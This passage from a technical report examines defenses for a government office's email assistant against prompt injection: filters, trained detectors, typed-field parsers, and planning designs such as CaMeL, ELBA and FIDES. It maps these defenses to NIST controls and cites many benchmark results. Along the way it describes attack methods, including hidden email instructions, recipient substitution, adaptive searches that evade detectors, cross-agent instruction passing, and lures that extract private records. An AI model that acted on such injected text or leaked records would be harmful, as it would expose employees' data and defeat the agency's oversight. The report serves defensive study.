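Rewording is harder to catch. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe a system that checks an agent's tool calls, partly by searching text for protected values. If x is a protected value, such as an employee's ID number, and y is the text of an outgoing message, the check finds a match when

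ψ(x) occurs in y for some ψ in Ψ,

where Ψ is a finite list of encodings and the software first puts y into a standard form for each one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrase, translation and splitting a value into fragments all fall outside the list.

A rule-based filter on inbound mail has the same limitation. A polite paraphrase of an instruction is not encoded data in any ordinary sense, because the filter can process the text but misclassifies its purpose. AC-4(4) would therefore not require the system to stop it. A Spanish email is arguably encoded data to a filter that handles only English, but the office would then have to block everyone who writes in Spanish.

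### Three filters for the office's email

Suppose the agency is choosing among three filters to place between its mail server and the assistant.

A rule-based scanner applies fixed checks in ordinary code. It might reject attachments over a certain size, remove text invisible to human readers, decode Base64 and search for forbidden phrases. The same email always gets the same result, and an assessor can test each rule. The scanner can guarantee that no email containing a listed phrase reaches the assistant. Like the phrase list in Alam and colleagues' gateway, it will miss reworded instructions and block some harmless messages.

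A trained detector is a model that has learned from examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each message a score, and the software blocks the message if the score is at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless messages. A detector can recognize wording that nobody put on a list, but its developers can report only how often it was right on a particular test set.

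Those results depend heavily on the test. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested PIGuard, a published detector, on instructions meant to take effect immediately and on instructions that wait for a trigger. As released, PIGuard caught 24% of the immediate instructions and 47% of the delayed ones. After further training on similar examples, it caught about 94% of each. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a comparison by the developers of one guard model, four of the models that screen for several kinds of unsafe text missed 5% to 13% of the unsafe items on one test set and 16% to 43% on another.

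False alarms matter too, because nearly all email is harmless. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, describes earlier research that treats a very low false-positive rate as a primary requirement for this reason. Suppose 10 of 10,000 emails contain an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. It will flag 9 attacks and about 100 harmless emails, so more than nine in ten flagged emails will be harmless.

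A typed-field parser keeps the email's text out of the assistant's context and passes on only values of fixed types. For the personnel office, the fields could be the request type (one of eight), a reply date within the next 365 days, and whether the request is urgent. If the public used a web form, ordinary code could fill in these fields. With a free-form email, a separate model would have to extract the values, and code would check each one against its permitted type and range.

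*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes this kind of restriction for agents. A model that reads untrusted data can pass types such as integers and true-or-false values, but never free text, to a model that chooses actions. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) permits true-or-false values, whole numbers, decimals, dates and choices from a fixed list, and requires a minimum and a maximum for every number.

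The office's three fields allow at most 8 × 365 × 2 = 5,840 different messages, so each message from an outsider can give the assistant at most about 12.5 bits of information. This limit holds even if the outsider completely controls the model that extracts the values. None of the possible messages contains a sentence or an email address, so the outsider cannot use them to choose a recipient.

The values can still be wrong. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a malicious file that tricks a model into classifying it as an invoice. The attacker gains little, because submitting a real invoice would have had the same effect. A wrong value could do more damage in the personnel office if the agency added a field for an employee number, because an outsider could then choose whose file the assistant opens. Checking that the number is valid would not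 prevent this, so the specialist should enter it herself.

Typed fields also discard most of what the sender wrote. The assistant would know that someone wanted to verify an employee's job history by Friday, but not that they asked about a gap in 2019. When a task in the masking design needs text that does not fit a permitted type, such as a person's full name, the user sees the question, the original content and the proposed answer, and approves, edits or rejects the answer.

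| Filter | What it can guarantee | What can still get through | What the office loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based scanner | No email that matches a rule reaches the assistant | Any instruction that the rules do not describe | Honest emails that match a rule |
| Trained detector | Nothing about an individual email | Instructions that score below the threshold | Honest emails that score above it |
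| Typed-field parser | Only permitted values reach the assistant | A false value of a permitted type | The question's wording and details |

The parser is also the closest match for AC-4(14), since a short list of types and ranges is a fully enumerated format. NIST counts text in a written language as unstructured data, which has no structure or has one that does not lend itself to rules for flow decisions. A scanner and a detector both try to classify such text, while the parser does not pass it on.

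None of the three filters enforces Policy 1, which covers CUI leaving the agency, because each examines only incoming mail. They also can't fully enforce Policy 2, because if the agency let the assistant reply automatically to certain types of request, an outsider could still trigger a reply by sending one of those requests.

### Filters against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who adapted their messages after each failure. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

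Three of the 12 defenses relied on prompts, three on training, four on separate filters and two on secret signals that an attack should disturb. Some were for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules, and the rest were for prompt injection. Each attack repeated a cycle of proposing a message, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and using them to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this cycle in four ways: calculations on the model's internal values, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model wrote new variants, and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

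The four filters were tested with both the search and the contest. The search covered 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark and tried up to 800 messages in each. The table gives the results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard message that comes with AgentDojo. The median number of attempts counts only scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Filter | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median attempts needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
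|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack and was the most effective filter against the search, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. PromptGuard barely reduced the number of completed tasks but did little to stop attacks. The results also depended on the model behind the filter. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a filter, 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor.

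The search received each detector's verdict and confidence score, which an outsider emailing the personnel office would not see. The human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but did not know which defenses were in place. In 29 scenarios attacked by both the participants and the search, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. An outsider would have less feedback than either, but could download a published detector such as PIGuard and practice on it before emailing the office.

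Many successful attack messages did not look harmful, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors could not flag them without also flagging a much larger amount of legitimate text. The personnel office would have the same problem. "Please copy our benefits administrator on your reply" could come from an honest outsider or an attacker, and a filter cannot determine from the wording whether anyone at the agency approved that recipient.

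### Tests in 2026

Later tests have also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defenses on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across the defenses, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The defenses that did best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. Benchmarks have started to include adaptive attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) starts with an injection found on a web page and, if it fails, has a model revise it based on what the agent did.

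The most encouraging result for filters comes from a side experiment by Kurakin and colleagues. They switched off Google's external defenses in their main tests, but here they left them on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Their automated attacker succeeded in 6 scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each, and an older public attack succeeded in 2. They did not repeat the experiment without the defenses, so the results do not show how much of the resistance came from the filters and how much from the model. The automated attacker also ran on a weaker model than Gemini 4 Argon.

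Filters on outgoing text can work better when they look for something specific. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used application code to check responses before delivery. The personnel office could use a similar filter to stop Social Security numbers from leaving. It would not catch a summary of a disciplinary case, so it would enforce only part of Policy 1.

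### Filters as one layer of defense

The usual reply to these results is that a filter can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated attacks. In their tests, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46. An office that received dozens of suspicious emails from one sender would have some warning. Kurakin and colleagues also recommend several layers of defense instead of relying on the model alone.

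This argument is sound, but it doesn't justify making a detector the mechanism that enforces the policy. NIST's advice to consider the trustworthiness of filters covers those that are "critical to information flow enforcement", and how critical a filter is depends on what other checks apply before a message is sent. If ordinary code later checks where the recipient's address came from, an attack that the detector misses still has to pass that check. If the security plan named the detector as the only enforcement of Policy 2, the agency would have to justify relying on a mechanism that adaptive attackers beat most of the time in the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

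With Protect AI or PIGuard in place, the agent in those tests also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 39% instead of 74%. Raising the detector's threshold would restore some of those tasks but let more attacks through. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their limited resistance to attacks if they were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms. The agency should therefore set the threshold by how much legitimate mail the office can tolerate losing, and rely on something else to enforce Policy 2.

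### Pipelines and independent filters

Several cross-domain enhancements concern how filters work together. AC-4(28) requires a linear pipeline, so that data cannot skip a filter. AC-4(29) requires software that ensures the filters run in the right order and finish without errors, and AC-4(31) keeps content that fails a check out of the receiving domain. Under AC-4(32), the process that moves data between pipelines only confirms that filtering is complete and passes the data on. It must not filter the content itself. NIST wants this process to be as simple as possible, which rules out using the assistant's own model.

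Ordinary code can meet all of these requirements. An email could pass through the size and attachment checks, conversion to plain text, the scanner and the detector, in that order. But if the assistant's search tool can also open the original mailbox, the model can read the unfiltered email and the pipeline is no longer linear. The agency would have to give the assistant access only to the filtered copy. Even then, the pipeline ensures only that every filter ran, and the detector could still be wrong.

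AC-4(27) requires redundant and independent filters for each type of data, to avoid a single point of failure. NIST defines independence as a different code base and supporting libraries, and multiple independent system processes. Its example is two image filters that use JPEG libraries from different vendors. The requirement makes sense for images because a file that exploits a bug in one library will probably not work on the other.

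The important differences between detectors are mostly in their training. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all versions of BERT, an older type of language model, and their developers trained all three on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks. An agency could meet NIST's definition by running two of them in separate processes on software from different vendors, yet both might miss the same attack if its wording were unfamiliar. If both used the same machine-learning library, they would not meet the definition either.

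If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, an attack gets past both 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both. Neither figure is a good estimate for an attacker who keeps rewriting a message until it passes both detectors. Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks still worked against several filters combined.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) makes a better case for combining filters. It argues that several detection methods that work in different ways are harder to evade than a stronger version of one method. It also says that the defenses that last tend to use properties an attacker cannot easily change, such as where the text came from. Its argument is compatible with the results for stacked detectors, since an attack can become harder and still succeed.

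By that standard, two BERT detectors are a poor pair even if they satisfy AC-4(27). A detector and a typed-field parser would be better. An attacker might reword an instruction until the detector passed it, but the parser would still have no field that could hold the instruction. The parser would also take up staff time, because the specialist would have to read the email herself to find out what the sender asked.

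## Does keeping untrusted text away from the planning model enforce the policy?

A typed-field parser keeps an outsider's sentences away from the assistant, but then the specialist has to read the email herself. She can avoid this if the work is split between two models, one that reads the email but cannot act and another that decides what to do without reading it. This split stops outside text from adding steps to the assistant's plan. It enforces only part of the agency's policy, though, because on its own it does not stop that text from determining the recipient or keep CUI inside the agency.

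### Two enhancements on separation

AC-4(2) requires a system to enforce its flow policies with "protected processing domains", which NIST describes as processing spaces that have controlled interactions with other processing spaces. They differ from security domains because two of them can exist in one system under one policy. In NIST's example, a system assigns each process to a domain and each piece of information to a type. Its rules determine which domains may access which types and how the domains may signal each other.

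AC-4(21), which FedRAMP requires for some cloud services, calls for separating the flows themselves. NIST's examples include separating inbound from outbound traffic, and service requests from their responses. According to myctrl.tools' *AC-4(21) Information Flow Enforcement*, the Defense Department also applies AC-4(21) to cloud services at its impact levels 4 to 6. Neither FedRAMP nor the Defense Department specifies which separations are required.

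### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary software controller moves data between them.

Suppose the specialist asks for a summary of an outside email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email, and the controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, so the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the result as VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display VAR2. A hidden line in the email could corrupt the summary, but the privileged model, which can send email, never receives the text of the email or the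 summary.

Both roles can use the same underlying model, because the separation depends on what the controller puts in each context and which tools it offers each role. Willison allows one exception to the separation. If an answer is chosen from a fixed list, the controller can check it and pass it on, as a typed-field parser would.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. The quarantined model's summary can also mislead the person who reads it, for example by persuading the specialist to paste part of a personnel file into an outside website.

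Two years later, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) described another flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers had found. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address so that the document goes to the attacker.

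The personnel assistant has the same weakness. The dual-model pattern keeps an outside email from adding a send to the plan, which is part of what Policy 2 requires, but the email can still determine the recipient of a send that the specialist requested. The pattern does not enforce Policy 1 at all, because the controller passes CUI to the email function like any other text.

### CaMeL, step by step

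The researchers' answer was CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data that the tools will return. If the specialist asked the assistant to answer an outside query from an employee's file, the plan might look like this:

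```
query = get_email(message_id)
file = get_personnel_file(employee_id)
draft = ask_quarantined_model("Answer the query from the file", query, file)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the sender's address", query)
send_email(recipient=address, body=draft)
```

An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, runs the plan, records which values it computed from which others, and gives each value tags called capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes two kinds. "Sources" record where a value came from, and "readers" record who may receive it. They do the same jobs as the integrity and confidentiality labels in the agency's flow policy.

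| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `query` | Outside sender | Anyone |
| `file` | Agency records | Staff cleared for the file |
| `draft` | Outside sender and agency records | Staff cleared for the file |
| `address` | Outside sender | Anyone |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the policies. The `send_email` call fails Policy 1 because the recipient is not cleared to read `draft`, and it fails Policy 2 because `address` came from the outside sender. The system can block the email or ask the specialist to approve it. If she types the address herself, the call passes Policy 2, but someone still has to approve the release of CUI.

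A hidden instruction to mail the file to an attacker arrives inside `query`, after the privileged model has written the program. The instruction can change the contents of `draft` or `address`, but it cannot add a sixth line.

For this task, CaMeL gives the same result as a single label for the whole context. It does better when tasks are unrelated. In the five-step session described earlier, CaMeL would allow the second notice of the office's opening hours, because neither its text nor its address depends on the documents the assistant read in between. The protection would fail if the application let earlier summaries into the privileged model's context.

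CaMeL could also reduce the number of places CUI goes. Willison points out that the privileged model's provider never receives the tools' results, and that the quarantined model can be smaller and run locally. The agency could rent a powerful model for planning and run the model that reads personnel files on its own systems. The specialist's request would still go to the outside provider, so it should not contain CUI.

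### Security and completed tasks

The original tests of CaMeL used AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) says they showed a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks and much better security than three simpler defenses: limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports how often two kinds of attack succeeded against an agent running on GPT-5.2 with no added defense. Of 935 instruction attacks from AgentDojo, 0.2% succeeded, so they are a weak test of what CaMeL adds. Of 108 attacks that gave the agent false data instead of instructions, 49.1% succeeded.

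When CaMeL separated the two models but had no policies, 25.0% of the data attacks succeeded, because the quarantined model extracted false values and the plan used them. Turning on policies in CaMeL's normal mode reduced the rate only to 23.1%. The testers traced this to a bug that dropped a value's label when the quarantined model extracted it from a tool's result. In strict mode, which also tracks implicit flows, no attack succeeded.

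In strict mode, the agent completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% when undefended. Part of the drop may come from a rule the testers added that also checked the agent's final answer to the user for unsafe data. The personnel office allows untrusted drafts on the specialist's screen, so it might see a smaller drop.

Planning before reading any data can lower task success even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with no policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that required several agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planning may recover some of it.

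### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the agent committed to a plan too early. A tool's result would show that the agent needed a step that was not in its plan, and a conventional agent could have added that step.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by how much of the work an agent can plan in advance. An ordinary program can add the highest-rated headphones under $200 to a shopping cart without a model reading anything. Summarizing reviews requires a model to interpret text, but the steps stay the same whatever the reviews contain. The design cannot support a request to follow all the instructions in a set of incoming emails, because the steps have to come from the emails.

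An earlier analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, put 81% of tasks in the headphones category, 19% in the reviews category and none in the last. These results are encouraging for routine work, but benchmark requests usually specify what the user wants. If the specialist forwards an email and types "please deal with this", the planning model has almost nothing to plan from, so she would have to read the email first and give a more specific instruction.

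Planning first does not always reduce the number of completed tasks. Chow and colleagues built a web agent, Baya, that completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 66.7% for a conventional agent with access to the websites' programming interfaces. In a separate security test, attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time against the conventional agent and never against Baya. But the researchers had documented each website's operations by hand, and Baya averaged 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the conventional agent. They also excluded attacks that change a task's outcome without adding steps, such as a seller tricking the agent into buying a counterfeit.

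### Choosing among permitted branches

A plan can contain branches, and untrusted data can determine which one runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They do not count it as a breach of control-flow integrity, their term for the guarantee that untrusted data cannot add new paths to the plan.

Policy 2 is stricter than that guarantee. Suppose the specialist tells the assistant to acknowledge the email if it is urgent. The plan has a branch that sends an acknowledgment, and an outsider can trigger it by writing "urgent". The assistant has followed its plan exactly, but outside text has caused it to send a message.

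Branches that depend on a model's output are common. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) analyzes 242 CaMeL plans for AgentDojo tasks and finds an average of 3.7 branches per plan, about half of which depend on a model's output. In plans for operating a computer through its screen, one version of the system averaged 39.7 branches, and about 60% of them depended on a model.

CaMeL's strict mode can apply the label of a branch's condition to the steps inside that branch, so a policy can block the acknowledgment. The interpreter still misses an implicit flow that Garby and colleagues identified, which occurs when an assignment is skipped. The agency could instead write an exception that allows an acknowledgment with fixed wording to the original sender. An outsider could then trigger that message but not change its wording.

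### Policies that someone has to write

CaMeL enforces only the policies it is given. Willison cites the researchers' admission that users must write and maintain these policies, and that frequent approval requests can tire people into accepting everything. A federal agency already has to write flow policies to complete AC-4, so some of this work is already required. But a rule such as "CUI may not go to outside recipients" can be checked only after someone has determined who may read each type of record, which tools send data out, and which addresses the agency trusts.

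Software can find some policy violations before the plan runs. *CaMeLoT* translates a plan into a form that a model checker can read. The checker tests every possible path through the plan against the policies. If a path violates a policy, the checker produces an example of the violation, and the privileged model revises the plan. Checks on who may read a value must still wait until the plan runs, because the permitted readers may not be known earlier. Early checking would therefore help the personnel office more with Policy 2 than with Policy 1.

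### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when an agent passes work to a second agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly handled the text as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into a plain-English request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted, read the hidden instruction, and added the email to its plan.

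In a larger test based on AgentDojo, protecting each agent separately reduced successful attacks from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every attack that still succeeded crossed between agents in this way. The proposed solution passes instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result. No attack succeeded against that version with any of the five models.

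The personnel assistant would face this problem if it sent requests to another agent, such as a payroll department's. Under the assembly reading of AC-4, the request is a flow into the second agent's context, and the outside text in the request should keep its label. An agency that examined each agent separately could miss this.

### Letting the quarantined model use tools

A quarantined model without tools cannot look anything up after reading an email. In Zhou and colleagues' approach, Language-Based Agent Control, agents write type-checked Haskell programs, and a sub-agent can read untrusted text and then call tools, subject to label rules.

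The ELBA system uses an existing Haskell library that keeps a current label for each running computation. When a computation reads outside text, its label becomes less trusted, and the library checks the new label before each later action. The main agent can run a sub-agent in an isolated computation, so reading an email there changes only the sub-agent's label. The sub-agent's result comes back as a sealed, labeled value. The main agent can pass this value, without reading it, to a send function that checks the recipient and the label.

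In the personnel office, a sub-agent could read an outside question about leave, look up the relevant policy and draft an answer. It could not send the draft, because its label would be untrusted. The agency would still have to restrict the sub-agent's searches, because a hidden line in the question might make it open the wrong employee's file.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on 21 workplace chat tasks from AgentDojo. The table shows how many tasks each system completed with no attack present.

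| Model | CaMeL with policies | ELBA with policies | CaMeL without policies | ELBA without policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Opus 4.8 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 16 |
| Sonnet 5 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 14 |

With policies on, ELBA completed fewer than half of the tasks, but about twice as many as the other system. It also took about three times as long to run. The two systems' policies were not identical, so part of the difference may come from the policies rather than the design.

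Both systems resisted every attack in the benchmark, with or without policies, so the benchmark could not show whether the policies helped. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a harsher test on ELBA alone, changing its code so that any sub-agent that read an attack received the attacker's text as its only instruction. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, the benchmark scored 29 of 2,940 runs as breaches, but the researchers checked these by hand and found that all 29 were scoring errors, so no attack succeeded. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

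This test is better evidence for enforcement than a low attack rate on an unmodified model, because it assumes that the sub-agent has already been deceived. But it covers one simulated workplace, and the result depends on the researchers having written the right policies for that workplace.

### What the agency can claim

An agency that builds its assistant this way has the strongest case for meeting AC-4(2). It could state that the planning model and the model that reads outside text have separate contexts and permissions, and that ordinary code controls everything that passes between them. NIST lists SC-39, on process isolation, as a related control, so the agency should also explain how it protects that code and the stored values from other processes.

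Under AC-4(21), an organization could claim that a CaMeL-based assistant separates outside text from the text that determines its plan. It could not claim that the assistant separates outside text from CUI, because the quarantined model reads both when it drafts an answer. Even the first claim would not hold for an ELBA sub-agent that chooses tools after reading an email. The organization could instead claim AC-4(1) for ELBA, since ELBA bases its decisions on labels, and for CaMeL with its policies on.

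Under the base control, a plan written by a model is not an approved authorization. Even without an attack, the privileged model might misunderstand the specialist and plan to send CUI to an outsider. With two models and no policy checks, the agency can claim only that outside text cannot add a send to the plan. To claim it enforces Policies 1 and 2, the agency also needs correct labels and a check before every call to a tool that can send data out, including a rule for branches that outside text can influence.

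None of these designs makes the assistant immune to prompt injection. The quarantined model may still follow the hidden line and write a misleading draft, and both policies allow that draft to appear on the specialist's screen.

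## Can labels be tracked during a run and checked before each tool call?

An assistant that must write its whole plan before reading anything cannot do much with a request like "please deal with this". Instead, the model can choose one step at a time while ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that works this way. FIDES could enforce both of the personnel office's policies, but only with stricter rules than those in its published tests.

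### How FIDES works

FIDES stores the conversation so far, a label for that conversation, and a set of named variables, each with its own label. A program called the planning loop passes messages between the model and the tools.

1. The specialist's request enters the conversation with the label (public, trusted).
2. The model proposes a tool call. The loop labels the call according to the conversation in which the model chose it, and it labels each argument separately.
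3. The loop compares these labels with the tool's policy and refuses to run a call that fails. In the tests, it also told the model about the refusal so that the model could try something else.
4. If the tool runs, code labels each field of the result. A field that would make the conversation's label more restrictive goes into a variable, and the model sees only the variable's name. Other fields enter the conversation as text.
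5. The model can pass a variable to another tool by name. The loop substitutes the stored value before it checks the call, and the value keeps its label.

Hiding fields in this way slows label creep but leaves other fields visible. For example, the model can see when an email arrived, because the agency's gateway recorded the time, but it can't see what the outsider wrote.

When the model needs to know what a variable contains, it can inspect the variable, which adds the text to the conversation and raises the conversation's label. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the variable and specify the type of answer, such as yes or no. The answer goes into a new variable whose label records its type, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source but reject a sentence.

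Such a rule would need an exception to Policy 2, as some branches in a CaMeL plan do. The agency should also limit the number of answers, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 (2¹⁰) cases.

### The personnel assistant, step by step

Suppose the specialist selects an outside email and an employee's record on her screen and asks the assistant to answer the email using the record.

| Step | New value or proposed call | Label | Conversation's label afterwards |
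|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Body and sender's address, both hidden | (public, untrusted) | (public, trusted) |
| Read the personnel file | File, hidden | (CUI, trusted) | (public, trusted) |
| Have the quarantined model draft an answer | Draft, hidden | (CUI, untrusted) | (public, trusted) |
| Propose sending the draft to the sender | The call itself | (public, trusted) | (public, trusted) |

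Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for the last step. Under the first, a tool call with consequences may run only if

ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(argument₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argumentₙ)

is trusted. Under the second, everyone who would receive an argument must be one of its permitted readers. The email fails the first policy because its recipient and body are untrusted, and the second because an outsider may not read CUI.

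The first policy is stricter than Policy 2, which lets outside text influence the wording of a reply. FIDES can also apply a rule to each argument, so the agency could require a trusted call and a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body. As with CaMeL, a typed address would then satisfy Policy 2 but not Policy 1. If the model had inspected the email's text, the conversation would have become untrusted, and the call would fail Policy 2 even with a typed address.

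### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. After the researchers removed cases that the benchmark scored wrongly, 152 attacks succeeded without defenses. FIDES let 21 attacks through with its policy checks off and none with them on. A basic agent that used the same kind of checks but hid no values also stopped every attack, so the main benefit of hiding values was that the agent could complete more ordinary tasks.

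The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack when the agent ran on o1, a stronger model.

| Simulated setting | No policy checks, nothing hidden | Policy checks, nothing hidden | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

The averages are about 84%, 44% and 61%. With GPT-4o, FIDES averaged only 50%. Many of its failures in banking were refusals the policy required, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

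Hiding values can also make a model guess. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The model could see the amounts but not the descriptions. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password, which did not violate any policy.

The security result is weaker evidence than a count of zero suggests. The researchers used one fixed attack, and they labeled a field untrusted if the benchmark ever placed an attack there. This labeling meant that no attack could arrive in a field the software wrongly trusted, though that could easily happen in an office.

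The tested policies also differ from the agency's. For sending email, Costa and colleagues allowed a call that broke the confidentiality rule if the model had chosen it in a trusted conversation, and they ignored the integrity labels of the call's arguments. That policy would let the personnel assistant send the draft, with CUI in the body, to an address taken from the outsider's email. They reason that a disclosure in a trusted conversation is probably intentional. That assumption may suit a personal assistant, but Policy 1 forbids the disclosure even if the specialist intends it.

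They also defined a combined policy that requires both checks to pass, though they used it for only one tool. This policy would stop the CUI from leaving, but an outsider could still choose who receives a public message, so the agency would have to add its own rule for recipients.

### What FIDES can leak through its choices

Garby and colleagues, who developed the LLMbda calculus, object that FIDES does not track secrets through control flow that depends on data. Costa and colleagues concede this in the FIDES paper, where they claim explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that if the steps the agent took were applied to two sets of stored data with the same public part, the results would also have the same public part. It does not cover what an observer could learn from which steps the agent took.

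Suppose the assistant inspects a personnel file and sends a standard acknowledgment only if the file records no disciplinary case. The acknowledgment and the typed address are both public, and the assistant passes both by name, so the email goes out. An outsider who knows the office's practice could infer from getting no reply that there is a case.

Costa and colleagues explained their choice before this criticism appeared. They argued that full noninterference would in effect forbid any tool call with public results after a call that may read secrets.

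The gap matters less for Policy 2 because FIDES labels the call itself, based on the conversation in which the model chose it. If an instruction in an outside email leads the model to make a call, that call is untrusted, and the check can block it even if its arguments are harmless.

Garby and colleagues also say that exceptions for short answers make it hard for a reviewer to tell an intended release from a leak. Costa and colleagues tested a version without enforced answer types, so their results do not establish how safe those exceptions are. A third objection is that the guarantee covers one fixed agent loop and not programs that a model writes. This is a limitation, but an agency that deploys only that loop may not need broader coverage.

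### Whether the model does the enforcing

In FIDES's published algorithm, the planning loop evaluates the policy in ordinary code and stops any call that fails. This contradicts the claim in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement. The model does decide which variables to inspect, and its mistakes can prevent it from completing tasks, but it cannot override the check. Shim and colleagues did not run FIDES, explaining that it has a different purpose and does not fit into the benchmarks they used.

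Their attacks still expose a problem the personnel office could have. In all three, an outsider talks directly to an assistant that holds someone else's private records, and no planted instruction is needed.

- **Collaborative Workspace Lure:** The outsider shares a page with a blank section and asks the assistant to contribute its notes.
- **Semantic Obfuscation:** The outsider lists true and false facts about a person and asks the assistant to delete the ones that do not match its records. The entries that remain are true.
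- **Channel Decoupling:** The outsider asks by email for a one-word reply, while a shared page asks the assistant to write down the details.

The researchers first tried these attacks on a prompt that told the model to verify identities and get consent before answering a request for information. They then tried the attacks on their own defense, FlowSeal.

| Attack | Sensitive items leaked with the consent prompt | Sensitive items leaked with FlowSeal |
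|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Workspace Lure | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Semantic Obfuscation | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Channel Decoupling | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Two earlier attacks had leaked only 1.9% and 3.0% of items against the same prompt. The new attacks worked because the model did not classify the task as a request for information, so it never started the consent procedure.

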